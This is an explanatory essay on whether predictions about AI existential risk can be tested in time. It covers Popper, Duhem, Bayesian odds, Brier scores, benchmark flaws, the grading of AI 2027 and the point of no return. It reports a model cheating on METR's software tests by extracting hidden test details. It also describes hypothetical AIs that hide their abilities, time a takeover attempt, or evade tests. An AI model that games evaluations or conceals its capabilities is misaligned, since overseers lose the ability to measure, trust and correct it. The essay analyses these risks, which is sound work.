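# Testable and Unfalsifiable Predictions about AI Risk, and Whether the Disagreement Can Be Settled in Time

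## The dispute and the ideas needed to follow it

Researchers, technology executives and forecasters disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Some put the probability near zero and others near one. Here "concerned" describes people who assign a high probability, and "sceptical" describes people who assign a low one.

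Much of the dispute is about evidence. Sceptics complain that the case for AI catastrophe makes no predictions that anyone can check beforehand. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make this charge against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People worried about catastrophe answer that the decisive observation may be the catastrophe itself, so anyone who waits for proof waits too long. Both complaints can be correct, because a warning can be true and urgent even if it is very hard to test and little evidence supports it.

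### Arrival, speed and danger

People who argue about AI risk often confuse three questions: when powerful AI will arrive, how fast it will improve after that, and whether it would cause a catastrophe. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level.

Takeoff has long been a dispute of its own. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson expected gradual change over decades, like the Industrial Revolution, while Yudkowsky expected a jump to superintelligence within a few hours to a few years. Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what people intend, later took up the gradualist side and made it measurable by predicting that world output will double over some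 complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years. Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

Takeoff speed matters because it determines how much warning people get. In a slow takeoff, they see the change coming, try out slightly weaker systems and correct mistakes. In a fast one, the conventional view may still be that powerful AI is thirty years away when it arrives, so safety work has to be done in advance, without trial and error. A slow takeoff could still be dangerous. Astral Codex Ten describes it as muddled and hard to steer, with governments and companies competing and nobody in overall control.

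Suppose a new model finishes in an hour a programming job that takes a skilled person a week. Most people would move their timelines earlier, but the result is much weaker evidence about takeoff. An example from Yudkowsky's side of the debate shows why. Suppose an AI's effective intelligence triples every year, but people can measure it only vaguely. The rise from 5 points to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while the rise from 66 to 200 changes society completely. Because the growth rate is the same throughout, an observer who sees modest gains in the early years cannot tell from them how abrupt the later years will feel.

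The programming result may have no bearing on the risk of catastrophe. It fits the views of both a sceptic who already expected very capable, controllable systems and a concerned person who expected capable, uncontrollable ones, so it favours neither. Faster progress implies greater danger only under further assumptions. For instance, early arrival raises the danger if safety work needs a certain number of years, but someone who doubts that premise can accept a short timeline without becoming more worried.

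In *Why They Disagree* (2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong looked for the sources of the disagreement. They used several language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into current facts, forecasts, causal beliefs, definitions and values. On existential risk, they counted 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. When they paired optimistic with pessimistic conclusions from different speakers, the models judged that 82 percent of the pairs contradicted each other, compared with 37 percent in the debate over jobs. The contradictions came mostly from forecasts and causal beliefs, and seldom from facts about the present.

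Their comparison of two computer scientists illustrates this. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. They differ over how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects countermeasures to keep pace with threats, with personal AI assistants blocking manipulative messages much as a spam filter does. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine and adds that an existential failure allows no second attempt. Podcast guests are not a representative sample, and the models had to infer many premises that speakers left unstated, although two human coders checked the arguments of thirty speakers. If the pattern holds more widely, new facts about today's systems can settle the disagreement only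 where the two sides' causal beliefs lead them to expect different facts.

### Falsifiability

The sceptics' standard of testability comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count strongly against it. In the lecture *Science*, Popper (1957) traced the idea to Vienna in 1919, when he compared Einstein's theory of gravitation with the psychology of Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler.

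Einstein's theory implied that the sun's gravity bends starlight. Photographs taken during a solar eclipse should therefore show stars near the sun shifted slightly outward, compared with photographs of the same stars at night. Arthur Eddington's expedition looked for the shift in 1919 and found it. The prediction impressed Popper because it was risky. The theory would have failed if the shift had been absent, and before Einstein everybody would have expected it to be absent.

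Popper could find no such risk in the psychologists' theories. He imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life to save the child. A Freudian could explain the first by repression and the second by sublimation. An Adlerian could say that both men felt inferior and needed to prove their daring, one by committing a crime and the other by attempting a rescue. Popper could think of no human behaviour that either school could not explain, and he came to see that apparent strength as a weakness. He concluded that supporting evidence should count only when it comes from a prediction that could easily have failed.

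People who use "unfalsifiable" as an insult tend to overlook two further points in Popper's lecture. He allowed for degrees of testability, with some theories more exposed to refutation than others. He also denied that an untestable theory must be false, and thought that much of what Freud and Adler wrote was important and might one day become part of a testable science. Showing that a view of AI risk is unfalsifiable therefore means that its proponents cannot claim certain kinds of support for it, but leaves open whether the view is wrong.

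Popper's standard also fits some claims about the future better than others. He modelled it on the universal law. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, no number of favourable cases can prove such a law, but a single genuine counter-instance refutes it. "No AI system will ever cause an existential catastrophe" is a claim of this kind, but only a catastrophe could refute it. No number of safe years can refute "AI will cause an existential catastrophe some day". Adding a deadline makes that claim refutable, since a forecast of a catastrophe by the end of 2050 is false if none has happened by then. We can't work out what to expect next year from these claims alone. Someone has to derive earlier consequences from the theory behind the forecast, which requires other assumptions.

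### The assumptions that travel with a prediction

The French physicist Pierre Duhem saw the difficulty in physics. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, he argued that an experimenter who tests one hypothesis also relies on theories about the instruments and everything else involved in the prediction. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of those theories is wrong, but the experiment does not show which.

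Duhem's example was the old theory that light consists of tiny projectiles. Together with Newton's other assumptions, it implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault measured the speeds and found that light travels slower in water. Many took this to refute the projectile theory. Duhem replied that Foucault had refuted the system as a whole, which included assumptions about how water and air attract or repel the particles, and that a determined physicist could have changed one of those assumptions and kept the projectiles. He compared the physicist to a doctor, who must judge from symptoms of the whole body which organ is at fault, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take out the wheels and examine them one by one. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the argument from physics to all knowledge. Philosophers now call it the Duhem–Quine thesis, and they call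 the additional premises auxiliary assumptions.

Astronomers twice defended Newton's mechanics by proposing an unseen planet, but this worked only the first time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* recounts how Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted. Astronomers kept the theory and dropped the assumption that the solar system had only seven planets, and calculations by Adams and Leverrier led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers proposed another planet, which they called Vulcan. Vulcan did not exist, and the anomaly remained until Einstein's general theory of relativity explained it.

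Evidence still limits what people can reasonably believe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Larry Laudan objects that writers slide from the weak claim that a failed prediction leaves some choice about what to revise to the far stronger claim that evidence hardly constrains that choice. Popper came to accept that theories yield predictions only together with auxiliary assumptions, and that adjusting these assumptions is a normal part of science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he still condemned adjustments made only to escape refutation. The astronomers' proposals, including Vulcan, meet that standard because people could test each one by pointing a telescope at a specified place.

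Christiano's forecast about world output is an example of the same structure in the AI debate. It follows from gradual technical progress only if that progress shows up in economic statistics, and Yudkowsky gives two reasons why it might not. Regulators may keep self-driving cars off the road for years after the cars work. And an AI that means harm may hide its strength. Suppose its measured intelligence is 200 and doubles every six months, and it guesses that it needs 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity. Its best plan is to hide its strength for a year, until it reaches 800. In either case, technical progress could be smooth while the graphs show little change and then a sudden jump.

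One of the two assumptions is easier to check, since anyone can look for working products that regulators are holding back. Concealment is harder to check, because an AI that hides an ability well looks from outside like one that lacks it. Sceptics also rely on auxiliary assumptions. Those who treat the good behaviour of present systems as evidence about much stronger ones assume that the behaviour will carry over.

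### Evidence by degrees

If auxiliary assumptions can soften nearly every refutation, a simple division into testable and untestable claims is too coarse. Probability gives a finer measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* defines the probability of a hypothesis given some evidence as the probability of both together, divided by the probability of the evidence. Write this out for two rival hypotheses, divide one expression by the other, and the probability of the evidence cancels. What remains is Bayes' rule in odds form:

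posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability of the first hypothesis divided by the probability of the second before the observation, and the posterior odds are the same ratio after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true.

*Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) uses a medical test as an example. One patient is sick for every four who are healthy, so the prior odds of sickness are 1:4, a probability of 20 percent. The test comes back positive for 90 percent of sick patients and 30 percent of healthy ones, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 90/30, or 3. Multiplying the prior odds by 3 gives posterior odds of 3:4, a probability of about 43 percent. A negative result has a ratio of 10/70, or 1/7, which lowers the odds to 1:28 and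 the probability to about 3 percent.

The same arithmetic applies to Duhem's problem. Doubt about an auxiliary assumption weakens the evidence but does not make it worthless. Suppose there is an even chance that the test kit has spoiled, and that a spoiled kit gives a positive result 30 percent of the time whether or not the patient is sick. The probability that a sick patient tests negative is now 40 percent, the average of 10 and 70, and for a healthy patient it is still 70 percent. The ratio for a negative result weakens from 1/7 to 4/7, and the probability of sickness falls only to 12.5 percent. A doctor who doubts the kit still has some reason to suspect the disease, but less than before the test.

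On this account, an observation tests a view of AI risk to the extent that its probability under that view differs from its probability under a rival view. If the ratio of the two probabilities is 1, the observation does not test either view, however dramatic it is. Popper's refutation is the extreme case, in which an observation has zero probability under one theory and so refutes it alone. Most evidence about AI falls between these extremes. Weak evidence can still add up, since ten observations with a ratio of 1.2 each have a combined ratio of about 6 if they are independent under each hypothesis.

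To use any of this, people have to state their expectations as numbers. One dry day does not show that a forecast of a 70 percent chance of rain was wrong, but a long series of such forecasts can show how accurate they are. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the weather forecaster Brier (1950) introduced in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. For each forecast, one takes the gap between the stated probability of every outcome and what happened (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if not), squares the gaps and adds them up. The Brier score is the average of these sums, and it runs from 0 for perfect foresight to 2 for complete confidence in the wrong outcome every time. (Many later users count only the event itself, which halves the scale.) After a 70 percent forecast of rain, the score is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 if it rains and 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98 if it stays dry.

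Forecasters can expect the best score when they state the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes there is a 70 percent chance of rain and says so can expect an average score of 0.42, while one who believes the same but says rain is certain can expect a worse 0.60. Knowledge also improves the score. In Brier's illustration, it rained on three occasions out of ten, and the forecaster scored 0.19, whereas saying "30 percent" every time would have scored 0.42.

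Scores of this kind distinguish superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts, from people who only sound confident. This is one reason the superforecasters' disagreement with AI experts over the size of the risk attracts attention. But the method needs many forecasts with known outcomes. An existential catastrophe can happen at most once, and if it does, there may be nobody left to score the forecasts.

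## What makes a forecast about AI checkable in time

The eclipse test of Einstein's theory worked because the astronomers knew what to look for, when to look, and what each theory predicted. To be checkable in time, a forecast about AI must specify the same things, and people must be able to settle it while they can still act on the answer.

### Four conditions

A forecast is easier to check if it comes with resolution criteria, which state what will count as the forecast coming true, by when, and who decides. Two forecasts graded in *2025 in AI predictions* show why precise wording matters. Elon Musk predicted that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human" in 2025. The grader marked this "mostly false" but found it hard to evaluate, because AI is strong at some tasks and weak at others. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have artificial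 general intelligence (AGI) by the end of that year, and he defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he could. That definition is eccentric, but it was specific enough for the grader to mark him wrong without qualification.

The forecast also needs a fixed date, and a loosely worded deadline may not be enough. Some people take "by 2030" to mean before 2030 begins and others before it ends, a difference of a year.

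The result of a forecast has to come early enough for people to act on it. How early depends on what they would do. If a government needs two years to set up an inspection system, a warning one year ahead won't help it much.

Finally, the rival views must imply clearly different probabilities for the event. Suppose the concerned view implies an 85 percent chance that some model will pass a certain benchmark score this year, and the sceptical view implies 80 percent. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 85/80, or 1.06, and raises an undecided person's confidence in the concerned view from 50 percent to about 51.5. An event with probabilities of 60 and 15 percent under the two views would shift that person's confidence more, whether or not it happens. If it happens, the ratio is 4 and confidence rises to 80 percent. If it doesn't, the ratio is 40/85, or 0.47, and confidence falls to 32 percent.

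### Four forecasts compared

| Forecast | Wording settles it | Fixed date | Answer comes early | Rival views differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will cause extinction by 2100 | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| AGI by 2030 | No | Nearly | Perhaps | On timelines, less on danger |
| A named evaluator will report a named capability by the end of 2030 | Yes, with care | Yes | Perhaps | Depends on the capability |
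| A model will score X on benchmark Y this year | Yes, with care | Yes | Yes | Usually little |

A forecast that AI will cause human extinction needs careful wording. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates extinction from irreversible collapse and from a permanent loss of human influence over the future, which might come amid prosperity. A forecast of "extinction" leaves out the other two. It also needs to define "cause", because people could do the damage with an AI system that works exactly as they intended. Careful drafting could fix these problems but not the timing. Nobody would be left to use the result if the forecast came true, and a forecast of extinction by 2100 could not be proved wrong until 2101.

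"AGI by 2030" can't be checked as worded because it doesn't define AGI, and people already dispute whether AGI has arrived. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI declared the AGI era after its model GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, disagreed. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and does not claim that Astra has it. ARC Prize had also said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI. So someone who forecast AGI by 2030 can claim to be right already or keep waiting, depending on whose definition they use.

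Naming an evaluator and a capability removes much of this freedom, because a specific organisation has to publish a specific finding. Researchers have asked people from both camps a question of this form about AI evading shutdown. But the forecaster then has to predict the evaluator's conduct as well as the technology. Organisers of a forecasting survey for 2025 asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could persuade people from medium to high. The question ended without an answer because OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk framework that April.

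The benchmark forecast is the easiest to settle, but its result may not help decide between longer-term views. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses the same survey, which had 421 participants. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40 percent, and the actual best was 40.7 percent. Participants who expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected this later, but the two groups were about equally accurate over the year.

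Epoch AI explains that a person can have long timelines without expecting slow progress on benchmarks. Eli Lifland, who has short timelines, and Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take decades, differ mainly over how much benchmark scores reveal about progress towards AGI. A year of scores that both expected cannot settle that disagreement. The survey is weaker evidence about the dispute over danger because three-quarters of the participants gave more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, so it mostly compared concerned people with each other.

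### How well-formed questions go wrong

A forecaster can name the test, the threshold and the date, and still not get an answer. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, had this problem when it tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, in this case 50 percent, where length is the time a skilled human would need. Sol's detected cheating rate on the software tasks was higher than that of any public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task, it hid code in its interim submissions to extract information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

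The result then depended on how METR treated the cheating. Its standard method counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If the attempts count as successes, the estimate exceeds 270 hours. If METR discards them, it loses all its data on several informative long tasks and gets 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

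Suppose two people had bet on whether METR's tests would show a time horizon above 24 hours for Sol. The person who said no would win under METR's standard method but lose under either alternative. If they had agreed to accept only a robust measurement, neither would win, because METR considers none of the three figures robust.

A better rule about cheating would have solved only part of the problem. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* notes that only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, so the suite provides little evidence about performance at that length. METR did conclude that Sol was not far beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend. That conclusion may well be right, but it is too imprecise to settle a bet about hours. It also depended on access that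 OpenAI controlled. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight.

Even without cheating, Astra got very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 depending on the harness, the software that surrounds a model and determines what it retains between steps. Its 99.9 percent came from the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, where a model carries forward only the notes it selects, Astra's best score was 62.7 percent. At the lowest level of reasoning effort above none, it scored 98.0 percent in the Provider Adapter harness and 17.5 percent in the Standard one.

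ARC Prize considers both scores valid because they measure different things, and it now publishes both with labels. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows how well a model performs with the memory features its developer built for it. A forecasting question about whether a model would score 90 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 would have had two correct answers if it didn't name the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the same effect for Sol in July, before Astra came out.

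In other cases the test itself is faulty. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from open-source projects, and a model solves one if its code passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model did not solve consistently. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. For example, some tests required a specific function name that the problem description never mentioned.

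This works out at about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark. A model that solved every other problem and none of those would have scored about 84 percent. The median participant in the 2025 survey forecast a best score of 88 percent by the end of the year, and the result was 80.9 percent. Part of that error may have come from trusting the test too much rather than from overestimating AI. A model could still score above 84 percent, because models had seen some of the answers. Every leading model that OpenAI checked could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for certain tasks, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

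OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that one too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of its tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some tests are too strict, while others are so lax that an incomplete fix passes. Pass rates had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones to reach that score. A forecaster who predicted 80 percent would have been right, but no one would have known exactly what had improved.

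### The expert panel and its ambiguous 23 percent

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, had difficulty with the wording of a survey question. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) presents early results from a panel of AI scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts. The institute gave panelists slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked them to predict what percentage of the panel would, at that date, pick each one as the best match for reality. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and independently develops new cures for cancer. The average prediction for that scenario was 23 percent, and the institute at first reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of rapid progress.

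A reader objected that a share of the vote is not a probability. A candidate expected to take 55 percent of the vote may have an 80 or 90 percent chance of winning. The panel's figure can instead overstate the probability. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 10 percent chance. She expects 90 percent of her colleagues to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 15 percent to choose it even if it doesn't. She should then expect an average share of 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 15 = 22.5 percent, more than double her own probability.

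The institute corrected its wording, so the 23 percent now refers to panelists. It had a good reason for the design, because people may still argue in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas anyone can count votes, so the institute can score the forecasts. But the question now asks about votes rather than directly about which scenario will come true. Each answer therefore combines what a panelist believes about AI with what she believes about the other panelists, and a single number does not show how much each belief contributed.

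### AI 2027 as a set of gradable claims

A longer scenario can spread the risk of being wrong over many predictions. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a detailed story about a fictional company, OpenBrain. During 2027, its AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but detailed ones give people specific hypotheses to examine, even if each one is improbable.

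The group graded its own predictions early the next year in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). It converted each numerical prediction into a pace, where 1 means that events are moving as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. Averages over categories of prediction ranged from 58 to 66 percent of the scenario's pace, and the group's overall result was about 65 percent. When it counted every prediction separately, the mean was 75 percent and the median 84. The group preferred the lower figures because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power, which it did not want to dominate the result. That choice is reasonable, but it shows that the overall result depends on judgement as well as measurement.

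Dividing the time the story allows by the pace gives a date. The story's takeoff begins about 21 months after publication, and 21/0.65 is roughly 32 months, or December 2027. The takeoff ends about 33 months after publication, and 33/0.65 is roughly 51 months, or mid-2029. The group gets the same range but then moves the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because it expects computing power and research staff to grow more slowly.

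The individual results varied widely. The scenario predicted annualised revenue of $18 billion for the leading company, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. It predicted a best score of 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5 percent. The grade for coding time horizons depends on which version of the prediction is used, because the group originally published a graph with an error. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as on a central trajectory from the group's model and 0.66 times as fast as on the faulty graph.

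One of the worst grades was for uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the work of software researchers. After the scenario appeared, METR published a randomised trial in which programmers took longer when they could use early-2025 AI tools. The AI Futures Project has since lowered its estimate of uplift at the start of the scenario. Its members told a reader that they now put uplift in late 2025 at about the level they had originally estimated for early 2025. The low grade therefore reflects an error in the starting estimate as well as in the predicted rate of change.

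The verbal predictions did better, and most were on pace by the group's own assessment, but they are easier to grade generously. In the scenario, companies updated their models "frequently", and the group judged that this had happened. One reader had taken "frequently" to mean retraining every day or week, which had not happened. The group also wrote that the leading American company was at most two months ahead of its rivals, but did not name the company.

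*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) graded the scenario again and estimated that progress was at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace, using about 75 percent as a working figure. The rise since the previous grading reflects changes in method as well as any change in the speed of AI progress. The group had dropped older predictions about benchmarks and computing power, and it now estimated uplift inside companies separately from uplift among the public. Its largest error was about how prominent AI would be in the public mind. The survey it had chosen as the measure showed no change, but AI seemed to the group much more prominent than a year before, and it wondered whether it should have chosen another measure. That may be right, but a forecaster who replaces a measure after missing the target makes the prediction harder to refute. The group did concede that the scenario was wrong about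 China, where the government had not consolidated the country's AI projects by mid-2026.

Some of the scenario's claims cannot be graded this way. Companies do not disclose how much computing power their largest training runs use, so the group could only guess that none had used substantially more than GPT-4.5, a model from February 2025. It is even harder to grade the passage in which OpenBrain's researchers wonder whether their model is committed to honesty or has only learned to be honest about things they can check. The group writes that a conclusive answer would require looking inside the model and reading its mind, which nobody can yet do well enough. A reader who commented on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* on the forum LessWrong complained that predictions about capability are graded rigorously, while claims that a model is aligned (that it reliably pursues what its developers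 intend) remain unfalsifiable until something goes badly wrong.

The takeoff itself has not happened yet, and the group doubted that anyone could be highly confident, even by the end of 2026, about whether it would begin in 2027. The central predictions of other ambitious scenarios are also unresolved. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a two-year scorecard for Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay of that name, still lists AGI by 2027 as "open" and both the intelligence explosion and superintelligence as "pending". The early grades are evidence about how soon powerful AI might arrive, but much weaker evidence about whether people could control it.

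### Rewriting a vague claim

Sceptics publish vague forecasts too. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), a reply to the scenario by someone who thinks it is "way off", predicts that at the end of 2027 "AI is still not meaningfully self-improving". Making the prediction publicly deserves credit, but two people could agree on every fact about AI in December 2027 and still disagree about whether it was "meaningfully" improving itself.

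A checkable version needs a quantity, and the speed of programming is one that researchers already measure. The AI Futures Project's latest update estimates how fast it is changing at AI companies. Kokotajlo's median is that AI currently doubles the speed of coding there, an uplift of 2, and that the part above 1 doubles every five months. On those figures, uplift after t months is

1 + 2^(t/5)

Ten months after August 2026, it would be 1 + 2², or 5. A more recent METR study than the trial with early-2025 tools found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2. METR thinks these numbers are too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. Someone who expects little change from results like these would be surprised by an uplift of 3. The question could then read:

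> Between 1 January and 30 June 2027, will METR publish a randomised trial in which experienced software developers complete their usual work at least three times as fast with AI tools as without them?

The resolution criteria would also say that METR's central estimate settles the question, and that the tools must be on sale to the public when the trial begins. A task would count as complete only when a human reviewer had accepted the code, so cheating on the automatic tests would not be enough. If METR published no such trial, or called its own estimate unreliable, the question would be void.

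Suppose that, if METR publishes a usable result, someone who trusts Kokotajlo's figures gives "yes" a 70 percent chance and a sceptic gives it 10 percent. A "yes" then has a likelihood ratio of 7 and a "no" has one of 30/90, or one third, so either answer would be informative. The first person has a reason not to go above 70 percent, because Kokotajlo's figures describe AI companies and a trial with other developers might show less uplift. The new question is also narrower than the old claim. A sceptic who lost could fairly point out that faster coding only partly speeds up AI research, because researchers also wait for computing power.

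The timing is harder to get right. If events move at 75 percent of the scenario's pace, the group expects AI to take over coding at the leading company in mid-2027, so the answer might give almost no warning. Moving the deadline to January 2027 would leave five more months to act. But Kokotajlo's figures imply an uplift of only 3 by then, exactly at the threshold, and the two sides' probabilities would be closer together, so the result would do less to show who was right.

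## The point of no return and the time left for evidence

A forecast of catastrophe is useful only until the point of no return, after which people can no longer prevent or reverse the outcome.

One can locate the point of no return by comparing, at each date, the probability of catastrophe if people carry on as they are with the lowest probability they could still achieve. If a catastrophe is coming, people pass that point when the two probabilities become equal. *The date of AI Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) defines it more loosely as the day people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly.

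The word "significantly" can move the date by years. Suppose the risk on the current course is 40 percent, and the best possible effort would reduce it to 10 percent in 2030, 25 percent in 2032 and 38 percent in 2034. If only a cut of at least 20 points counts as significant, the point of no return falls between 2030 and 2032, but if 5 points is enough, it falls between 2032 and 2034. On the strict definition, it has not arrived even in 2034, because the risk can still be cut by 2 points. Kokotajlo concedes that influence over the future may decline over several years, and that the decline may already have begun. In that case, any single date is an approximation, and a forecaster who gives one should also state the threshold.

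### Other dates that people confuse with it

Kokotajlo wrote the post for people who were choosing careers by asking when AI would take over. They usually pictured the takeover as the day AI holds political power and gives humans orders. He argued that they should instead ask when it will be too late to change course, and he gave three examples of how that point could come before the takeover.

In one scenario, a company keeps a superhuman AI contained, but nobody knows how to align it, and competitors are about to release their own. There is too little time to convince the competitors of the danger, so the outcome is settled even if the AI needs years to conquer the world. In another, fairly weak AI systems spread through the economy, and so many people profit from them that politicians cannot slow development down. In the last, AI is even less capable and good at little except persuasion,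 but it has made public debate so tribal that no government or AI project will listen to a warning.

People may therefore pass the point of no return before or after AGI arrives, and in either case years before anyone sees a catastrophe. The examples show this is possible, but Kokotajlo doesn't estimate how likely each one is. The example about profits is less final than the one about competitors, because a serious accident could break the political resistance. In the example about persuasion, a forecaster's prediction could come true on schedule and still convince nobody with the power to act.

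Policies have different deadlines. Suppose an AI that can resist all human control will arrive in January 2032. A research programme that takes six years must start by January 2026, and an inspection system that takes two years must start by January 2030. An order to shut down data centres might still work in late 2031. Someone who favours the research programme may say in 2027 that it is too late. They would be right about the programme but wrong about the point of no return, which comes only when the deadline for the last effective policy has passed.

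### "Before" and "after"

Yudkowsky and Soares think the most important evidence cannot arrive in time. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book, they divide AI development into two periods. In the first, "Before", AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist attempts to change its goals. In the second, "After", one or more superintelligences could kill everyone if they preferred to. Developers can safely test alignment methods only in the first period, but those methods have to work in the second without a trial run.

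Their reason is that an AI in a laboratory test has no realistic chance of taking over, while a later one does. They compare this with testing whether a colleague, Bob, would make a good dictator by first making him mock dictator of his town. Bob may behave well while the townspeople are watching and can overrule him, but that is little evidence of what he would do with an army.

They also consider ways around the problem. Developers could trick a weaker AI into thinking it could take over, but they would be testing an AI gullible enough to be fooled. Developers could also try to read the AI's mind and recreate in the laboratory the state it would be in if it had a real opportunity. To know that the two states match, they would need a theory of how minds change as they become superintelligent, and nobody can test such a theory beforehand. A plan to have several superintelligences police one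 another would also have to work the first time.

Yudkowsky and Soares use Newton's mechanics to show that good evidence from familiar conditions can mislead under new ones. The theory passed thousands of tests, but it would have given wrong results for anyone sending cargo to a distant planet at close to the speed of light. The only warnings were small anomalies such as the orbit of Mercury. The example doesn't show how often such failures occur. A participant in the online discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, and that such an abstract argument cannot establish that AI is one of the high-risk cases.

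Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, argue that a long continuum, rather than a sharp line, separates a powerless agent from one that can easily take over the world. They place Microsoft somewhere in the middle, because nobody can simply switch it off but it cannot wipe out humanity. They also imagine people genetically engineering their children to be more intelligent over many generations. The descendants might eventually be able to defeat everyone else, but by then society would have met many intermediate generations and had time to correct mistakes. They expect the same of AI, and cite the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-5, during which OpenAI made its models far more controllable by releasing them, observing problems and fixing them.

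In the discussion of *A non-review*, a defender of the book replies that gradual progress does not remove the gap, because at some level of AI power a failure kills the people who would have learned from it. Methods developed before that point must still work once AI reaches it, however slowly it gets there. Another participant imagines an AI whose chance of a successful takeover rises by one percentage point a day, and which will make an attempt only when the chance reaches 23 percent. It behaves well for 22 days and then abruptly tries to take over, although its power has grown smoothly. If developers can make it overestimate its chance by five points, it makes the attempt on day 18 instead, and they have an 82 percent chance of surviving and learning from it.

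Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, finds this kind of patience implausible. He argues that several companies will run many copies of their models, and that even if every copy correctly calculated whether to try to escape, people might detect some of them. The models would also have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. He accepts that the outcome could be terrible, but expects a series of increasingly large failures first, so that humanity would have "had many shots and missed them all". A co-author of his research on scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, disagrees and expects the rate of observed misbehaviour to fall to zero as models get better at recognising tests, which would look like progress. If so, a falling rate would not show which of them is right.

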